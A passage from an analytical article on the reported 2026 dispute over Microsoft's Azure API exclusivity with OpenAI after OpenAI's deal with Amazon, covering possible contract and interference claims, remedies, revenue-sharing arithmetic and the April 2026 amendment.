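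Microsoft could have used these remarks to argue that OpenAI was selling much the same thing through another cloud. But the published terms do not prohibit products that compete with Azure's. ChatGPT's business version also competes with Microsoft's products, and nobody suggests that this makes it an API.

The April amendment does not show who was right either. Microsoft announced that OpenAI "can now serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider". The word "now" implies that OpenAI could not do this before, but that would be true even if only the ordinary API had been restricted, and not the SRE or Frontier. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, thought the new deal seemed to give Microsoft's "official blessing" to what was already happening. But companies sometimes ask for written permission they think they already have, to avoid a dispute.

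### Four possible designs

The disputed arrangement could have taken several forms, and the October and February wordings lead to different conclusions about a breach for some of them. The table below applies both wordings to four possible designs, assuming that each published summary accurately described the contract.

| Design | October 2025 wording | February 2026 wording | Does the answer depend on unpublished text? |
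|---|---|---|---|
| SRE on AWS, with model calls sent to Azure | Breach if the SRE is an "API product" | No breach | Yes, under the October wording |
| SRE and models both on AWS | Breach if the SRE is an "API product" | Breach if the runtime's calls are "stateless API calls" | Yes, under both |
| AWS sells Frontier, but Azure runs all of it | No breach | No breach | No |
| Custom models inside Amazon's own applications | Probably no breach, unless the models count as an API product | Probably a breach if the models run on AWS; none if they run on Azure | Yes, under both |

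Sending the SRE's model calls to Azure would have satisfied the February statement, but not necessarily the October terms. If the SRE was an API product under those terms, moving the calls would not have been enough, because the rest of the SRE would still have run on AWS. But Microsoft would have had little reason to sue over this, since it would have been paid for the calls.

If everything ran on AWS, the two wordings could conflict. An SRE that accepted a goal from the customer, wrote its own prompts and returned only the finished work would probably be a non-API product under the October terms, so OpenAI could put it on any cloud. But each request to the model might still be a stateless API call, which the February statement assigned to Azure. The full contract would have to show which rule took priority. OpenAI and Amazon probably intended the SRE to work this way, but the public documents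 are less helpful for this design than for any other.

The October terms also gave OpenAI the right to develop "some products" with third parties, but the published list does not identify them. If the contract excluded products like the SRE, both versions would have put OpenAI in breach, wherever the model ran. Microsoft would have found this hard to argue after announcing that collaborations like the one with Amazon were "always contemplated".

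Frontier is easy to reconcile with the contract if Azure runs all of it, because AWS would then be acting as a sales channel, and the published terms restrict where OpenAI's products run. The only complication is that the joint statement names only Microsoft and OpenAI as sellers of the stateless APIs. Microsoft might therefore have objected if Amazon sold ordinary API access as part of the Frontier package, but nothing in the announcements suggests that the package would include it.

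If Bedrock ran the models for Frontier's AWS customers, as Axios reported, OpenAI's position would have been weaker. The October rule about joint API products might not have applied, because Frontier was OpenAI's own product. But the February statement would have caused two problems. The companies had written that Frontier would "continue to be hosted on Azure", and Microsoft could have argued that the model calls resulted from a collaboration with Amazon. OpenAI would have needed to show that hosting the application on Azure was enough and that the statement did not cover the application's model calls.

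The February wording seems to fit the custom models quite well. Suppose a shopper asks an Amazon app whether a coat is waterproof, and the app sends the question and the product page to a customised OpenAI model. The shopper is using a finished product, so the app is not an API product. But the app's request to the model contains everything needed to answer it and results from OpenAI's collaboration with Amazon. Read literally, the joint statement requires that request to go to Azure.

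OpenAI could argue, as with the SRE, that this was an internal call and not a sale of API access. That argument is weaker here because OpenAI had announced that the models would be available to Amazon's developers, who would build applications with them much as API customers do. If Amazon received its own copies of the models, Microsoft might also have had a claim under its exclusive licence.

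## What Microsoft could have asked a court for

Microsoft could have accused OpenAI of breaking a specific promise in their contract, or of evading the contract in bad faith. Amazon had not signed the contract, so the likely claim against it would have been interference with that contract. Microsoft could have asked a judge to stop the launch, award it money, or rule on what the contract meant.

### Which law and which court

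Contract law in the United States is mostly state law. The states agree on the main principles but differ on some details, such as what evidence a judge may use to interpret a contract. Large companies usually choose one state's law to govern a contract, and many also agree to take disputes to private arbitrators. Microsoft and OpenAI have not disclosed which law governs the October agreement or whether it has an arbitration clause.

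In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised some of the contract's history in an order in Musk's lawsuit, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement in 2019 and amended it in 2021 and 2023. Her summary covers computing and licences but not governing law or arbitration. The 2019 version later became a trial exhibit, though the companies could have changed any clause on either subject since then.

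Two days before the *Financial Times* story, the judge ordered the parties to discuss sealing Microsoft's proprietary documents and to make admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. each day of the trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026). If Microsoft had sued over the Amazon deal, it would have faced similar arguments about how much of the contract to disclose.

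A stock market listing could also make the contract public, because companies normally attach their most important contracts to the public filing. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September it ruled out listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

An arbitration clause would probably have sent the claims against OpenAI to a private hearing. Amazon had not signed the contract, so Microsoft might have had to sue Amazon separately in court.

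To sue OpenAI and Amazon together without such a clause, Microsoft would probably have had to go to state court. Federal courts generally hear state-law claims only when no plaintiff shares a home state with any defendant. A company's home states include the one where it has its headquarters, which for both Microsoft and Amazon is Washington. A related federal claim, for example under copyright law, could have allowed the case into federal court.

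### Breach of a specific promise

Microsoft's most direct claim would have been that OpenAI had broken its promise of API exclusivity. Microsoft would have had to prove that the contract was valid, that it had met its own obligations under it, that OpenAI had not, and that Microsoft suffered a loss as a result. The companies would have fought mainly over whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

A company that breaks a contract is liable even if it honestly misread the terms. If the court had adopted Microsoft's interpretation, OpenAI could not have defended itself by showing that it had always believed its plans were allowed.

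Microsoft would have started from a stronger position than Musk because it had a long written contract. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers said Musk had invested "just a lot of money" in OpenAI "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). She later dismissed his claims for breach of an express contract and of the implied duty of good faith, but found that he had adequately alleged a contract implied by the parties' conduct, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*.

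### How a judge would interpret "API"

A judge would start with the contract's definitions. If the contract didn't define a term, its ordinary meaning in the software business would matter a great deal. Under section 1645 of California's Civil Code, for example, courts give technical words their usual professional meaning unless the parties clearly used them differently. Microsoft could have called engineers to testify that a stateful API is still an API, and that a runtime's requests to a model can be stateless API calls.

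If a contract term has more than one reasonable meaning, it is ambiguous, and judges look at evidence from outside the contract, such as earlier drafts, emails between the negotiators and the way the industry uses the word. New York judges generally decide from the document alone whether a term is ambiguous. California judges may look at the outside evidence first, because it can reveal an ambiguity that the words do not show. Whether the negotiators' emails counted could therefore have depended on which state's law governed the contract.

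Courts have faced similar questions when a new technology appeared after the parties had divided the rights to an older one. In *Random House v. Rosetta Books*, several authors had given Random House the exclusive right to "print, publish and sell" their works "in book form". Rosetta began selling electronic editions in 2001 under new licences from the authors, who included Kurt Vonnegut and William Styron. Random House sued Rosetta for copyright infringement and asked the court to stop the sales immediately.

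The judge refused. He thought "in book form" did not ordinarily include e-books, and he noted that the contracts dealt separately with other formats, which would have been unnecessary if the phrase covered everything. He also gave weight to e-book features that print lacked, such as searchable text. An appeals court upheld his decision in 2002. OpenAI could have argued similarly that a runtime able to resume tasks and control permissions was a different product from an API.

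*Boosey & Hawkes v. Walt Disney* (1998) is more helpful to Microsoft. In 1939, Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney to use *The Rite of Spring* in a motion picture, which became *Fantasia*. Disney released the film on video in 1991, and Stravinsky's publisher objected that the licence covered only cinemas. The appeals court found the wording broad enough to include video. It reasoned that a party who wants an exception to the natural meaning of a contract should negotiate for one.

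If the contract said "API" without qualification, Microsoft could have relied on that reasoning, since OpenAI would have been the party asking for an exception. If it said "stateless API", OpenAI would have been closer to Rosetta's position. The people who signed a film licence in 1939 were not thinking about home video, but both companies were already selling a stateful API in October 2025, so neither could plausibly have said that it had overlooked such APIs.

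### The February statement as evidence

Courts often give weight to how the parties behaved between signing a contract and falling out over it, on the theory that people are more candid about what they agreed to when they have no lawsuit to win. The joint statement Microsoft and OpenAI published in February fits this pattern fairly well, since it came four months after the October agreement and about three weeks before the threat became public.

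OpenAI would have quoted Microsoft's own word "stateless" against it. The hearsay rule would not have prevented this, because American courts generally let one side use the other's statements as evidence. Microsoft could have answered by citing the sentence that assigned stateless API calls from the Amazon collaboration to Azure.

The statement would have had less force if the contract itself was clear, and a New York judge might then have disregarded it completely. The companies had not presented the statement as an amendment, and commercial contracts commonly require amendments to be made in a signed document.

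OpenAI or Amazon might also have argued that Microsoft gave up its objection when it issued a statement welcoming the partnership. They would normally have had to show either that Microsoft knowingly abandoned its right or that they reasonably relied on its words. Amazon signed its contracts on the day of the statement, so it would have struggled to show that the statement led it to sign. It had a better argument that it relied on the statement for the $15 billion payment due at the end of March.

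### "The spirit, if not the letter"

Almost every American contract includes an unwritten duty of good faith and fair dealing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, lists "evasion of the spirit of the bargain" as an example of bad faith. The *Financial Times* attributed a very similar complaint to Microsoft's executives.

The duty matters most when a contract leaves one side some discretion. Suppose the contract let OpenAI decide which of its products counted as APIs. If OpenAI had added a trivial memory feature to its ordinary API and classified it as no longer an API so that AWS could host it, Microsoft would have had a good argument that OpenAI was abusing that discretion.

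But a court cannot use the duty of good faith to add a promise the parties never made. The California Supreme Court held in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000) that the duty cannot impose obligations "beyond those incorporated in the specific terms of their agreement". Courts in New York and Delaware apply a similar limit, and they are especially reluctant to intervene when experienced companies have negotiated a detailed contract.

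A New York dispute over shop rent shows how strict this limit can be. The Tailored Woman, a clothing shop, rented the lower floors of a building for a sum that included a percentage of its sales there. It later took space on the fifth floor at a fixed rent and moved its fur department there. The landlord complained that the shop was diverting sales to avoid the percentage. In 1955 the state's highest court held that the shop was free to move the department because nothing in the lease prevented it.

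OpenAI would have said that it was doing the same thing by taking new business where Microsoft's right did not apply. The October terms would have strengthened its argument, because they expressly allowed non-API products on any cloud and judges seldom find bad faith in conduct that a contract permits.

Microsoft would also have needed to keep the good-faith claim distinct from its main claim, because courts often dismiss a good-faith claim that only repeats an allegation of breach. If Microsoft's executives had doubts about the letter of the contract, the company probably should not have relied on the good-faith claim alone, unless the SRE turned out to be an ordinary API under another name.

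### The claim against Amazon

The claim of interference with contract comes from a dispute between two London opera houses. In 1852 the soprano Johanna Wagner promised to sing only for Benjamin Lumley's theatre, but Frederick Gye offered her more money to sing at Covent Garden. Lumley sued both. In *Lumley v. Gye* (1853), the court decided that a person who knowingly persuades someone to break a contract can be liable to the other party, even if that person never signed the contract. American courts later adopted the rule.

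The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed California's version of the requirements in Musk's case. Adapted to this dispute, Microsoft would have had to prove five things:

- It had a valid contract with OpenAI.
- Amazon knew about the contract.
- Amazon acted intentionally to bring about a breach or disruption of it.
- A breach or disruption actually happened.
- Microsoft suffered damage as a result.

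Amazon could hardly have denied knowing about the exclusivity. Microsoft had announced it in January 2025, and Amazon's guidance to its sales staff suggests that the company had thought carefully about the limits. But Amazon could have said that it had never seen the detailed terms and had relied on OpenAI's account of them.

Microsoft had recently made a similar argument in its own defence. Musk had accused it of helping OpenAI's leaders betray their duties to him, a different claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrong. Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any such duties, and that OpenAI had promised in their contracts that the deals would not break obligations to anyone else. Gonzalez Rogers held that this was not enough to avoid a trial, citing other evidence that included a 2018 email in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors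 knew of its commercial plans.

The jury decided in May that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), so the verdict did not settle what Microsoft had known. But the judge's earlier ruling suggests that a written assurance from OpenAI would not have guaranteed Amazon an early exit from the case.

In California, Amazon could have been liable without wanting to hurt Microsoft if it knew that its actions were certain, or almost certain, to interfere with the contract. Amazon would have answered that it expected no interference because it believed OpenAI could lawfully offer the product. Courts do not always excuse a defendant who was mistaken about that kind of legal question. The American Law Institute takes the view that someone who knows the relevant facts can be liable despite misunderstanding their legal effect. The jury in Gye's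 case, however, found in his favour, apparently because he had honestly thought that Wagner was no longer bound by her contract.

If OpenAI had not broken its contract, the claim against Amazon would probably have failed too. New York requires an actual breach, while California also allows claims over some disruptions short of a breach. Musk's interference claim against Microsoft failed because he had dropped the contract claim it depended on.

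Amazon still had reason to take the risk seriously, since juries can award punitive damages for interference but usually not for breach of contract. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered Texaco to pay Pennzoil $10.53 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages, for interfering with Pennzoil's agreement to buy part of Getty Oil. Texaco went bankrupt during the appeals, and the companies settled for $3 billion.

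### Suing before the launch

If Microsoft had sued before AWS started selling the SRE or Frontier, it would have had to show that OpenAI was going to break the contract, because it could not yet have proved that a customer's request had gone to the wrong cloud.

A company can sue early if the other side repudiates the contract, usually by clearly stating that it will not perform or by making performance impossible. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI had done neither. It said that it would respect the contract, and signing the Amazon deal did not prevent it from sending the model calls to Azure. That would have changed if OpenAI had insisted on using AWS for calls that the contract reserved for Azure, because a mistaken interpretation of a contract does not excuse a refusal to perform.

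Microsoft could also have asked OpenAI for a formal assurance that it would comply with the contract. In some states, a refusal would itself have counted as repudiation. But OpenAI would presumably have promised to comply with its own reading of the contract, which would have left the disagreement unresolved.

A declaratory judgment might have suited the dispute better. It rules on the parties' rights without ordering anyone to pay or to stop doing something. Either company could have requested one before the launch if the disagreement was real and specific enough. OpenAI and Amazon would have needed to disclose how the SRE worked, because a judge would not want to rule on a product whose design might still change.

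### Stopping the launch

Lumley also won a court order against Wagner herself. The judge would not force her to sing for Lumley, but he forbade her to sing for anyone else. Microsoft would have wanted a similar order, one that kept OpenAI's restricted services off AWS without specifying what OpenAI must build.

Microsoft would have needed a preliminary injunction to stop the launch before a trial. The US Supreme Court set out the federal test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and state courts use similar ones. The company asking for the order must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would be in the public interest.

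Musk's case shows how demanding this is. He asked for an order to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch". In March 2025 she refused the order because he had not shown that he was likely to win, according to Fortune (2025). She instead offered him a trial as early as that autumn, but jury selection did not begin until 27 April 2026. If a court had refused Microsoft a similar order, Frontier could have been on sale through AWS for months before a trial.

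The uncertainty about the word "API" would have made it hard for Microsoft to show that it was likely to win. Proving irreparable harm would also have been difficult, because courts usually find that money can compensate for lost sales. Microsoft's best answer was that a company that builds its agents on one cloud is unlikely to move them later, so Azure could lose customers for many years and nobody could measure the loss. In some contracts, the parties agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm, and Delaware courts often accept such clauses, but it is not known whether this contract had one.

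Microsoft would normally have had to post a bond to compensate OpenAI and Amazon if a court later decided the order was a mistake. The bond could have been very large for a delay to a product of this size.

### Proving lost cloud sales

Damages for breach are supposed to put the injured company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Microsoft would have needed to prove its lost profit with reasonable certainty. It could not have claimed everything AWS earned, because some AWS customers would never have used Azure and might instead have chosen another model on Bedrock or bought nothing.

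Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from sales through other clouds, which would have complicated the calculation of damages. If the Amazon deal brought OpenAI new customers, Microsoft would have earned money from sales that it said were unlawful, and OpenAI could have asked the court to deduct that money from the damages.

In this example with invented figures, AWS customers spend $100 million on the disputed service, and OpenAI receives all of it as revenue. Some of these customers would otherwise have bought directly from OpenAI and used Azure, earning Microsoft 30 cents in hosting profit for each dollar they spent. The others would not have bought from OpenAI at all, so Microsoft gains its 20% share of what they spend.

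| AWS customers' spending that would have gone to Azure | Lost hosting profit | Extra revenue share | Microsoft's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $24 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 30% | $9 million | $14 million | None; it gains $5 million |

A damages estimate would depend almost entirely on what customers would have done if AWS had not offered the service. Microsoft could have used surveys, sales records and the history of customers who had moved between clouds, but the product was new and had no past sales for comparison. OpenAI would have challenged any estimate. In Musk's case, the defendants tried to exclude four opinions of his damages expert before the trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Motions in Limine and Daubert Motion* (2026).

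The contract might also have capped damages or excluded lost profits, as many technology contracts do. In rare cases, courts make a party that deliberately broke a contract hand over some of its gains. The US Supreme Court did this in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), a dispute over river water in which Nebraska had knowingly risked taking more than its share. Microsoft would have struggled to get that remedy against OpenAI, which could point to a joint public statement that supported its interpretation of the contract.

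## What each company stood to gain or lose

Under the terms in force in March 2026, Microsoft would have earned money from OpenAI's sales through AWS even if Azure hosted none of the products sold. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, which accounted for almost half of Microsoft's cloud and software order backlog. A lawsuit could therefore have hurt Microsoft's finances. OpenAI had more to lose in the short term, because it was raising money and preparing for a trial.

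### Revenue shared in both directions

Until April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a revenue share, which is a percentage of sales owed whether or not the sales are profitable. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue from ChatGPT and the API, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling the models through Azure. Microsoft also shared revenue from its search engine, Bing, which uses OpenAI's models. These percentages come from press reports, not from the companies' published terms.

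OpenAI paid Microsoft $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to leaked documents described in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, though neither company confirmed the figures. They look low, since 20% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion would be $2.6 billion. A source quoted in TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025) said Microsoft had already subtracted what it owed OpenAI. That may account for much of the difference, but outsiders cannot check because Microsoft does not publish its sales from Bing and the Azure service.

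Microsoft's payments to OpenAI were fairly small at first. The Information reported in 2024 that they made up 5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $3.4 billion, or about $170 million a year. If Microsoft was paying OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling access to the models, that revenue would have been about $850 million a year.

OpenAI's payments were likely to become much larger. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the financial data company PitchBook, calculated from OpenAI's sales projections that the payments could have totaled $108 billion to $135 billion through 2030 under the old terms.

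Microsoft and OpenAI had confirmed in February that their revenue-sharing agreement covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, but did not explain how they would calculate Microsoft's share if Amazon kept a commission. OpenAI might have owed 20% of the customer's full payment or only 20% of what Amazon passed on.

### Where $100 of spending would go

A customer could buy OpenAI's technology from Microsoft, from OpenAI or, under the new plan, through AWS. The example below follows $100 of spending through each route. It relies on four assumptions:

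- The revenue share is 20% in both directions and applies to the whole $100. OpenAI owes nothing on the share it receives from Microsoft.
- OpenAI pays $67 for the computing behind a $100 sale. Rolfes estimates that computing took 67% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. That average includes the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free, so the true figure for a business customer was probably lower.
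- The computing costs the cloud company $37 to provide, leaving a hosting profit of $30. This is an invented figure, the same one used in the earlier example about damages.
- Amazon runs the models for AWS customers, charges OpenAI the same price as Azure and takes no commission.

| Route | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's profit | OpenAI keeps | Amazon receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from Microsoft on Azure | $80 | $43 | $20 | Nothing |
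| Bought from OpenAI, hosted on Azure | $87 | $50 | $13 | Nothing |
| Bought through AWS, hosted on AWS | $20 | $20 | $13 | $67 |

When Microsoft makes a $100 sale, it gives OpenAI $20 and covers the cost of running the model from the remaining $80. When OpenAI makes the sale, it pays Microsoft $20 in revenue share and $67 for hosting. On an AWS sale, OpenAI still owes Microsoft the $20 but pays Amazon for hosting.

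Microsoft would therefore lose $23 of profit for every $100 that one of its own customers moved to AWS, and $30 if the customer had been buying from OpenAI. It would gain $20 for every $100 spent on AWS by customers who would not otherwise have bought OpenAI's technology. On these figures, Microsoft would gain overall if at least 60% of the AWS spending came from these new customers.

OpenAI keeps $13 of every $100 in sales whether it sells directly or through AWS, so it would gain nothing by moving existing customers to AWS. To benefit, it needed AWS to bring new customers or provide cheaper computing. Even a modest commission for Amazon would take most of the $13. But if computing cost only $40 per $100 of sales, OpenAI would keep $40 either way, twice what it received when Microsoft made the sale.

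Microsoft's gain or loss depends mainly on who hosts the models. If AWS only took orders for Frontier and Azure did all the work, as GeekWire understood the plan, Microsoft would still receive its $87.

Microsoft was short of computers, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January that demand continued to exceed supply (Microsoft (2026)). If an OpenAI customer left Azure, Microsoft could probably offset some of the loss by renting the same machines to someone else, at least for a while.

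But a customer who leaves may take other business too. On the same call, Nadella said that the "vast majority" of customers of Foundry, the Azure service that offers AI models, also bought other Azure services, such as databases, as they grew. An insurer that builds its agents on AWS has a reason to keep its databases there too. This loss, which the $100 does not include, may have been Microsoft's largest potential loss.

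Frontier also competed directly with Microsoft's Agent 365, a system for managing a company's agents on any cloud. Nadella promoted Agent 365 on the January call, and OpenAI introduced Frontier eight days later. Microsoft's API exclusivity could not stop OpenAI from competing with Agent 365, but it might have kept Frontier off AWS, where many potential customers already had their data.

### Microsoft's stake and its order backlog

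Microsoft disclosed in October 2025 that its stake of about 27% in OpenAI was worth $135 billion, according to CNBC. At the price investors agreed to in February, 27% of OpenAI was worth about $197 billion, not counting the new money they were putting in. If a lawsuit had reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would have lost almost $20 billion on paper.

If Microsoft lost $30 on every $100 of spending that moved from Azure to AWS, customers would have had to move about $66 billion to cost it the same $20 billion. That is five times OpenAI's revenue for 2025. It is a much smaller share of sales over a longer period, because the payments that Rolfes projected imply total sales of $540 billion to $675 billion through 2030. Microsoft could have lost $20 billion if about a tenth of those sales had moved. The stake was therefore a strong reason to avoid a damaging fight in 2026, but not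 a reason to give up the hosting business for nothing.

Microsoft also depended on OpenAI as a customer. Its commercial backlog, the work customers have ordered but Microsoft has not yet delivered, rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Investor Metrics*. OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Hood said about 45% of the new total came from OpenAI, which works out at roughly $281 billion.

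In its accounts for the quarter ending 31 March 2026, Microsoft reported a backlog of $627 billion and said that no single customer provided more than 10% of its revenue. OpenAI was therefore far more important to Microsoft's expected sales than to its current ones. When an analyst asked whether this was risky, Hood pointed to the other 55% of the backlog, about $350 billion from a wide range of customers (CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*).

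A lawsuit would not have cancelled OpenAI's Azure order, but OpenAI needed outside money to pay for it. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI had told investors that it expected to spend about $665 billion on computing through 2030, and Amazon's investment, including the conditional $35 billion, was supposed to help cover that. If Microsoft had forced an end to the Amazon partnership, OpenAI, its largest customer, might have been less able to pay its Azure bills.

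### Scrutiny of Microsoft's cloud business

Microsoft was already facing investigations in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union over complaints that it used its software licences to give Azure an unfair advantage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is reportedly considering suing OpenAI after Amazon’s $50B deal*. Windows Central thought the investigations made a lawsuit "highly unlikely".

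In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into the investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had made in OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune (2024)). Bloomberg's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* argued that the underlying competition question was whether AI companies would remain dependent on the technology giants. Microsoft would have raised that question by suing to keep OpenAI's product off a competitor's cloud. It would also have had to give the other side internal documents about why it wanted exclusivity.

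Avoiding scrutiny was probably a secondary concern for Microsoft. The investigations were about its software licences, and a company does not break competition law merely by enforcing an exclusive contract. Musk's lawyers had already obtained many of Microsoft's documents about OpenAI. The person who told the *Financial Times* that Microsoft would avoid the scrutiny was familiar with OpenAI's position, and OpenAI benefited if people thought Microsoft would not sue.

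### OpenAI's funding, listing and lawsuits

The threat came at a bad time for OpenAI, which was still trying to raise about $10 billion from a wider group of investors, on top of the $110 billion it had announced in February. It hoped to finish by the end of March. Amazon had not yet paid its first $15 billion.

OpenAI was also preparing to go public in late 2026 or early 2027, possibly at a valuation of about $1 trillion. Tom's Hardware relayed the newspaper's warning that the dispute could worry potential investors, who would have wanted to know whether OpenAI could legally sell one of its main business products through the largest cloud company.

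In March, CNBC described a document in which OpenAI disclosed risks to prospective investors. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". It warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to find other partners. The Amazon deal reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft but gave Microsoft a reason to be less cooperative.

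Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if something goes wrong, so the warning does not show that OpenAI expected Microsoft to sue. An OpenAI spokesperson said that "similar language has been in place for years" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*).

OpenAI was already facing many lawsuits. In the document it described three by Musk or his company xAI, and at least 14 by ChatGPT users or their relatives. Musk's first case was due to go to trial in April, with OpenAI and Microsoft as co-defendants. If Microsoft had sued OpenAI before then, the two companies would have been defending their partnership in one court while accusing each other in another. Musk's lawyers could have used what either company said, so Microsoft also had a reason to wait.

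### Customers who were already on AWS

OpenAI was willing to risk a dispute partly because it was losing business customers. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI's share of corporate spending on large language models fell from 50% to 27% in about 18 months, while Anthropic's rose from 24% to 40%. Amazon's Bedrock offered Claude but not OpenAI's leading models, so Microsoft's exclusivity gave Anthropic an advantage with customers of Amazon's cloud, the largest.

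Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, complained in her April memo to staff about the limits of the Microsoft partnership, though she also called it "foundational to our success". According to GeekWire, she wrote that demand since the February announcement had been "frankly staggering". She added that OpenAI was working hard to turn AWS into a "scaled distribution channel", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*. Microsoft declined to comment.

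The published extracts from the memo give no sales figures, and Dresser was trying to motivate a sales team. She also did not distinguish customers new to OpenAI from those who wanted to move from Azure, a distinction that makes a large difference in the $100 example. Her complaint about Microsoft suggests she had new customers in mind, though. If she was right about them, Microsoft's 20% share would have made up for at least some of the hosting it lost.

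The memo is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions. Several weeks after Microsoft's threat, OpenAI was still building up its AWS business and telling its staff that Microsoft had held it back.

### What Amazon could fall back on

Amazon had less to lose than OpenAI if the launch stalled. It had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and could keep selling Claude, which many businesses preferred. OpenAI's $100 billion order for AWS computing was also largely safe from Microsoft's claim.

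But Claude no longer distinguished AWS from Azure, because Microsoft had added it to Foundry. More than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models there by January, and Nadella said on the April earnings call that the number doubled in the following quarter (Microsoft (2026)). A company that wanted both developers' best models from one cloud could get them from Azure but not from AWS.

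Amazon wanted OpenAI's technology to fill a gap in what it sold. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reported that Garman had said customers' questions about OpenAI's products on AWS were increasing rapidly. Amazon already sold Claude, so it could wait more easily than OpenAI could. It also had good reason to leave the negotiating to OpenAI and Microsoft, since only they could change their contract.

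### A plan to sue or a way to negotiate

Some observers, including the blogger deathfuel, called the threat a bluff. Others took it more seriously. Futurism's *Bizarre Love Triangle* described it as a signal that Microsoft was ready to fight.

There is decent evidence that Microsoft believed it had a claim. Its spokesperson called the exclusivity a "legal obligation" on the record, and according to reports from both sides, the companies interpreted the contract differently. Microsoft also had hosting profits and customer relationships to protect. The lack of a lawsuit in March or April is weak evidence about its intentions, because the threat depended on a breach and AWS had not yet launched either the SRE or Frontier.

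The timing and form of the threat suggest that it was a negotiating tactic. The companies were already in talks, and a hostile quotation in a newspaper carried little risk for Microsoft, which did not have to disclose documents, prove irreparable harm or publicly accuse its partner of anything. OpenAI, meanwhile, had to reassure investors. Any delay to the launch also helped Microsoft, since customers who wanted OpenAI's leading models would keep using Azure.

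Windows Central quoted someone close to Microsoft as saying that another court case was "the last thing OpenAI needs." This remark may be part of the same effort. If so, it was probably meant more as a reminder of how much a lawsuit would hurt OpenAI than as sympathy.

No outlet reported that Microsoft had taken the usual steps towards a lawsuit, such as sending OpenAI a formal notice of breach. Those steps are often private, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that Microsoft had not prepared a lawsuit.

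The evidence best supports the view that Microsoft made the threat to improve its position in the talks, with a lawsuit as a fallback if AWS launched the products without an agreement. "Bluff" is too strong a word, because nobody has reported that Microsoft had already decided not to sue. A settlement could give Microsoft new financial terms, which it could not easily have won in court. A judge could have enforced the old contract or awarded damages, but new terms required OpenAI's agreement. Microsoft obtained them in April when it gave up exclusivity.

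## How the April 2026 amendment ended the dispute

Microsoft and OpenAI announced new contract terms on 27 April 2026, less than six weeks after the *Financial Times* reported the threat. The terms allowed OpenAI to offer all its products on any cloud. For sales from that day on, it no longer mattered whether the SRE was an API product or whether its model calls were stateless. AWS started offering OpenAI's models the next day.

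### The old terms and the new ones

Microsoft and OpenAI published the same short list of changes. The 20% figures in this table come from press reports, and the rest from the companies.

| Subject | Before 27 April 2026 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI's products can run | APIs only on Azure, except for US national security customers; non-API products on any cloud | All products on any cloud |
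| Order of launch | No published rule | Azure first, with one exception |
| Microsoft's licence | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until an expert panel verified AGI, with no published cap | The same percentage through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap |
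| Microsoft's shares in OpenAI | About 27% | No change |

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the April 2026 amendment was at least the third revision since the start of 2025. API exclusivity was the main restriction that the earlier revisions had left in place.

The companies also removed AGI from the payment terms. In October, OpenAI had announced that the revenue share would last until the expert panel verified AGI. Microsoft could have lost several years of payments if the panel had done so in 2027, and OpenAI might have owed them indefinitely if it never did. The payments now have a fixed end date. AGI may still matter elsewhere in the contract. Until AGI was declared, the October terms limited the computing power behind any model that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of it. The April announcement does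 not mention that limit.

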